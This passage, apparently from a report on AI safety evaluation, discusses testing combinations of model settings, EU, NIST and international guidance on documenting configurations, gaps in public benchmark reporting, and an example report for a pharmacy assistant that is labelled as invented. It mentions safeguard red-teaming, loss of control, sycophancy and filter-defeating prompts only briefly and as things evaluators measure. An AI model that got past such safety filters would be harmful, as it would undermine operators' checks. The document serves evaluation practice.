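If an evaluator can narrow the list to three or four settings, testing every combination may be feasible. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) tested all 18 combinations of three retrieval methods, three models and a final processing step that was either on or off. The researchers ran each combination on 50 questions and graded the 900 answers from 0 to 2 for correctness. Without retrieval, the weakest model averaged 0.36 and the strongest 1.13. The gap narrowed once the models had documents, so a comparison without retrieval would have exaggerated the difference between the models in a product that uses retrieval. The final processing step did nothing, and the researchers included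 it to check that their analysis wouldn't find an effect where none existed. The experiment measured answer quality, but safety evaluators could copy both the design and the check.

When the list of settings is longer, evaluators have to select which combinations to test. *Pairwise testing*, a method from software engineering, chooses configurations so that every pair of values from different settings appears together at least once. According to *FairSense* (2025), 12 configurations are enough for ten settings with two values each, only one more than changing the settings one at a time. *Pimp My LLM* (2026) applied this kind of sampling, along with random sampling, to the settings that control how language models generate text.

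Pairwise testing can still miss a failure that needs three or more particular values. Any four settings with two values each have 16 combinations, so 12 configurations must leave out at least four of them. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reports that, in one study of software faults, testers could identify nearly all of them by covering every combination of six settings. That takes many more configurations than covering pairs, and safety failures may not follow the same pattern. A software fault often shows up the first time a tester runs the right combination, but an unsafe answer may appear once in 200 prompts, so each configuration also needs enough prompts to reveal a change in the rate.

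Testing only some combinations of settings can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of small language models using 16 of the 32 possible combinations, and warns that some effects are then impossible to tell apart, a problem statisticians call *aliasing*. Suppose an evaluator tests four of the eight combinations of high temperature, retrieval and a long system prompt, and uses the long prompt only when the other two are both on or both off. If failures rise in those two configurations, the cause may be the long prompt or an interaction between temperature and retrieval. The evaluator needs to test at least one more configuration to tell which.

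Sampling real traffic helps cover common combinations of settings, including ones that nobody thought to list, but it will probably miss rare ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would be unlikely to contain. To look for rare combinations, an evaluator can add configurations chosen at random from the full grid. If a failure needs particular values of three two-valued settings, 20 random configurations have a 93% chance of including that combination. If it needs particular values of six such settings, the chance is 27%.

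## What evaluators report about their configurations

A reader who doesn't know the settings behind a safety score can't tell whether it applies to a particular product. The European Union, the United States and an international network of testing institutes have now issued guidance that evaluators should record those settings, but few are made public. In the largest study of publicly reported results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting.

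### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the few most advanced models. A company can show that it meets them by following a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission and the EU's AI Board have since confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In August 2026 the page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list.

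That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers configurations in several places. Its introduction states that a risk assessment should consider not only the model but also, as far as a company can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may build it and the computing power available when it runs. An appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test measures what it is meant to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

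The most specific rules are about elicitation. A signatory has to do at least two things:

- match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study;
- match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools.

To work out the expected use, the company must look at the products it plans or is considering. It must also look at products that people already build on similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out similar uses of its own model. A company that tested a bare model for cyberattack risk and then sold it as a coding agent would break the second rule.

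Both rules are sensible, and together they cover the worst setting a user can reach and the settings most people use. The chapter also requires companies to test their safeguards under deliberate attack. Testers must receive access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with information such as the system prompt. Samwald and colleagues give 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

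The rules apply only to the full risk assessment that a company carries out before release and after certain later changes. Lighter tests during development need not follow the appendix. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Companies must also consider other risks, such as harm to public mental health, but they decide which of those count as systemic. A test of how a chatbot treats one suicidal user could therefore fall outside the code.

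Companies also report to the EU's AI Office, which is bound by confidentiality rules, so a hospital choosing between two models may never see the settings a company described to the regulator.

### American and international guidance

NIST released a draft of the American guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The January draft is probably still current, since the news list of NIST's AI centre showed no final version in early December.

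According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends that evaluators document their protocol settings, track results over time, and qualify their claims. It suggests publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment, even though changes in either can shift the results. An error bar around a benchmark score usually covers the choice of prompts and random variation at one configuration, so it can be narrow even if the score would be quite different at another.

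The Princeton researchers argue that the draft should make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of treating the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. In their tests of 14 models, they ran every task five times. They also want evaluators to report how results change with rewording, altered data formats and simulated technical faults. However, requiring repeated runs for every test would waste money on tests that need only an average over many prompts.

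The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a more practical list. It is the network's first best-practice document, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators should document:

- temperature, top-p and top-k, with reasons for the choice;
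- reasoning effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it answers;
- the company that served the model, because providers of the same model may use different quantisation or accept different lengths of text;
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them;
- the number of runs per item, and how the evaluator combined them into one score.

Evaluators should also keep complete logs for both the model and the judge, labelled with the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code. The network also suggests a quick check for serving problems, in which an evaluator runs a few items before the full test and compares the results with published scores. A large gap may mean that the provider is running a degraded copy of the model. But if nobody published the settings behind the earlier score, the gap could equally come from a different temperature or reasoning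 effort, and the evaluator can't easily tell which.

Every item on the list describes the test, with no matching entries for the product, although the network wants test conditions to resemble real use. An evaluator could document every item and readers still could not tell where the test and the product differ.

### Missing settings in public results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this information reaches the public. (Reuel was also a vice-chair of one of the European code's working groups.) The researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what a report should contain. They then built a database that combines test results, benchmark descriptions and model information. It holds about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

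Even the name of a benchmark can be ambiguous. In one example, GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH", but that figure is its accuracy on one group of advanced problems within a 500-problem version, as reported by one testing firm. The database therefore files each score under five levels, from the family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule.

To see whether an outsider could repeat a test, Reuel and colleagues checked whether evaluators had reported certain settings. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked for only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, for a total of 50,461.

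| Setting | Share of combinations without it |
|---|---|
| Maximum answer length | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agent tests only) | 100% |
| Limits on the run (agent tests only) | 100% |
| At least one setting on the list | 96.5% |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

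These figures probably overstate how secretive developers are. The database collects results from testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers. If a developer reports the temperature in a PDF but the person who copies the score into the database leaves it out, the field stays empty. Reuel and colleagues reply, in effect, that any other platform using the same sources would have the same gaps. That is true, and it matters to anyone who relies on those sources, but it doesn't show how much a patient reader could find in the original documents. Some frontier models also have no temperature control, although an evaluator could still write "provider's default".

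The short list is poorly suited to safety evaluations because it omits the system prompt, the filters, the number of documents retrieved and the number of answers drawn, any of which can matter more than temperature. An evaluator could complete the list and still tell a reader little about whether the score applies to a product. Reuel and colleagues also have a longer list of 28 fields, including a benchmark's purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of this list, the equivalent of three fields.

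Missing settings matter more when no other organisation has confirmed a result, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps must be due to chance, because the threshold is the same however few questions a benchmark has. On a test with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points. Without the settings, a reader can't tell which gaps are due to chance and which are due to different configurations.

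The developer was the only source for just 0.8% of safety benchmark results, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmark results. This is an advantage because independent testers are less likely to favor a model. But they usually can't see the product's system prompt or filter threshold, so they can describe only their own test, and the developer has to supply the product's settings.

Developers report some configuration details in their system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, states which results used the chat site's system prompt and that the production safeguards were off. Neither setting is on the short list of basic settings. But each company decides what to disclose and how to word it, so the disclosures are hard to compare or collect in a database.

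### A scorecard with one row per configuration

Gringras concludes from his scaffold experiments that evaluators need to test each configuration separately, and he proposes replacing the single overall score with a table. For his own study, the table might give each model four rows, one per configuration (direct access and three scaffolds), and four columns, one per kind of safety (bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy). Someone who runs Claude Opus 4.6 in a map-reduce scaffold could then see that its sycophancy score was 16.8 points lower than with direct access.

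One objection is that 16 cells are a lot to fill and read. Gringras had 500 sycophancy items, and a score of about 34% on that many items has a 95% interval of roughly 4 points either way. Suppose an evaluator can collect only 2,617 answers per model, which is enough to run Gringras's full set of items once. Each of the 16 cells would get about 164 answers, and the same score would have an interval of 7 points either way. Opus's loss of 16.8 points would still stand out, but a loss of 2 or 3 points, which could matter in a product with millions of users, would be hard to detect.

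A large table also produces false positives. Each model's scorecard allows 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct access. If no scaffold had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. Across six models and 72 comparisons, an average of three or four intervals would exclude zero. Companies and critics could each cite the chance results that supported their case.

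An evaluator can limit this by naming the important cells before running the test and by repeating any surprising result on new prompts. Gringras recommends this kind of preregistration, which he says is almost unknown in AI safety testing. He also borrows a method called *specification curve analysis*, in which a researcher repeats the analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and checks how much the conclusion changes. His main version has 18 combinations, which vary the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers, and a broader exploratory version has 384.

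Evaluators also need to name the judge on the scorecard. Gringras found that four of five exploratory findings would have changed, and some would have reversed, if he had detected refusals by keyword instead of using a language model as the judge. Two scorecards with identical rows and columns could therefore show different results only because the evaluators graded the answers differently.

The number of cells is less of a problem for the reader than for the evaluator, because someone who buys one product needs only one row. The scorecard has to mark the configurations that are in use so that readers can find their row. It should also leave untested cells blank, because filling them with an average would hide the differences the table is meant to show.

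### An invented report for a retrieval assistant

A useful report can be much shorter than a system card. The example below is invented, including every number in it. A pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers customers' questions with the help of medicine leaflets. Its staff use a second version that retrieves more leaflets. The evaluator begins with the settings:

| Setting | Tested | Deployed | Match? |
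|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system prompt | Release of June 2026, prompt version 14 | The same | Yes |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Documents retrieved | 0, 5 and 10 | 5 on the website, 10 in the staff tool | Yes, for 5 and 10 |
| Filter on answers | Off, and on at the production threshold | On | Yes, when on |
| Answers per question | 5, each graded | 1, with up to 4 retries | Yes |
| Search index | Exact | Approximate | No |
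| Leaflet collection | Copy from 1 September | Updated weekly | Only at first |
| Server | One request at a time | Batches of varying size | No |
| Language | English | English and Spanish | In part |

The evaluator asked 1,000 harmful questions, such as requests for help with poisoning someone, and drew five answers to each. The test also included 1,000 harmless questions with one answer each. The brackets show 95% intervals, calculated by treating the 1,000 questions, not the 5,000 answers, as the sample.

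| Configuration | Unsafe answers | Harmful questions with an unsafe answer in five tries | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, filter off | 0.6% (0.3 to 0.9) | 1.9% (1.1 to 2.7) | 2.0% (1.1 to 2.9) |
| 5 documents, filter off | 4.2% (3.3 to 5.2) | 10.5% (8.6 to 12.4) | 2.6% (1.6 to 3.6) |
| 5 documents, filter on (website) | 1.5% (1.0 to 2.1) | 4.0% (2.8 to 5.2) | 6.1% (4.6 to 7.6) |
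| 10 documents, filter on (staff tool) | 1.9% (1.3 to 2.5) | 4.9% (3.6 to 6.2) | 6.8% (5.2 to 8.4) |

Evaluators running a conventional test of the bare model would have published the 0.6% in the first row. At the website's settings the rate is about two and a half times as high, and a customer who keeps pressing the retry button gets an unsafe answer to 4% of the harmful questions. The second row shows what would happen if the filter failed, and therefore how much the assistant's safety depends on it. The filter also more than doubles the refusals of harmless questions.

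The staff tool's rate looks slightly higher than the website's. Both versions answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. The difference is 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.9. The evaluator therefore does not claim in the report that ten documents are riskier than five.

A language model judged the answers, and a pharmacist then read every answer it had flagged and removed the false alarms. The pharmacist also read 300 randomly chosen website answers that the model had passed and found none that were unsafe. A sample of that size is still compatible with as many as 1% of the passed answers being unsafe. The true rate on the website could therefore be about one percentage point higher than the table shows, and the report should include this uncertainty next to the 1.5%.

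The report ends with the settings and uses for which it claims nothing:

- questions in Spanish;
- follow-up messages after a refusal, as opposed to retries of the same question;
- prompts built to defeat the filter;
- more than five attempts at one question;
- leaflets added after 1 September;
- the approximate index and the busy server, whose effects nobody measured.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. The evaluator could rerun a few hundred questions on the live index in an afternoon, but a Spanish test needs new questions and a judge checked in Spanish. A pharmacy in a largely Spanish-speaking district would know from the list to ask for the Spanish test first.

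The pharmacy chain may not want to publish its system prompt or the filter's threshold, because an attacker could use them. Readers can learn from the first table that the test used the production values without seeing the values themselves. An outside evaluator who wants to confirm this could see the values in confidence.
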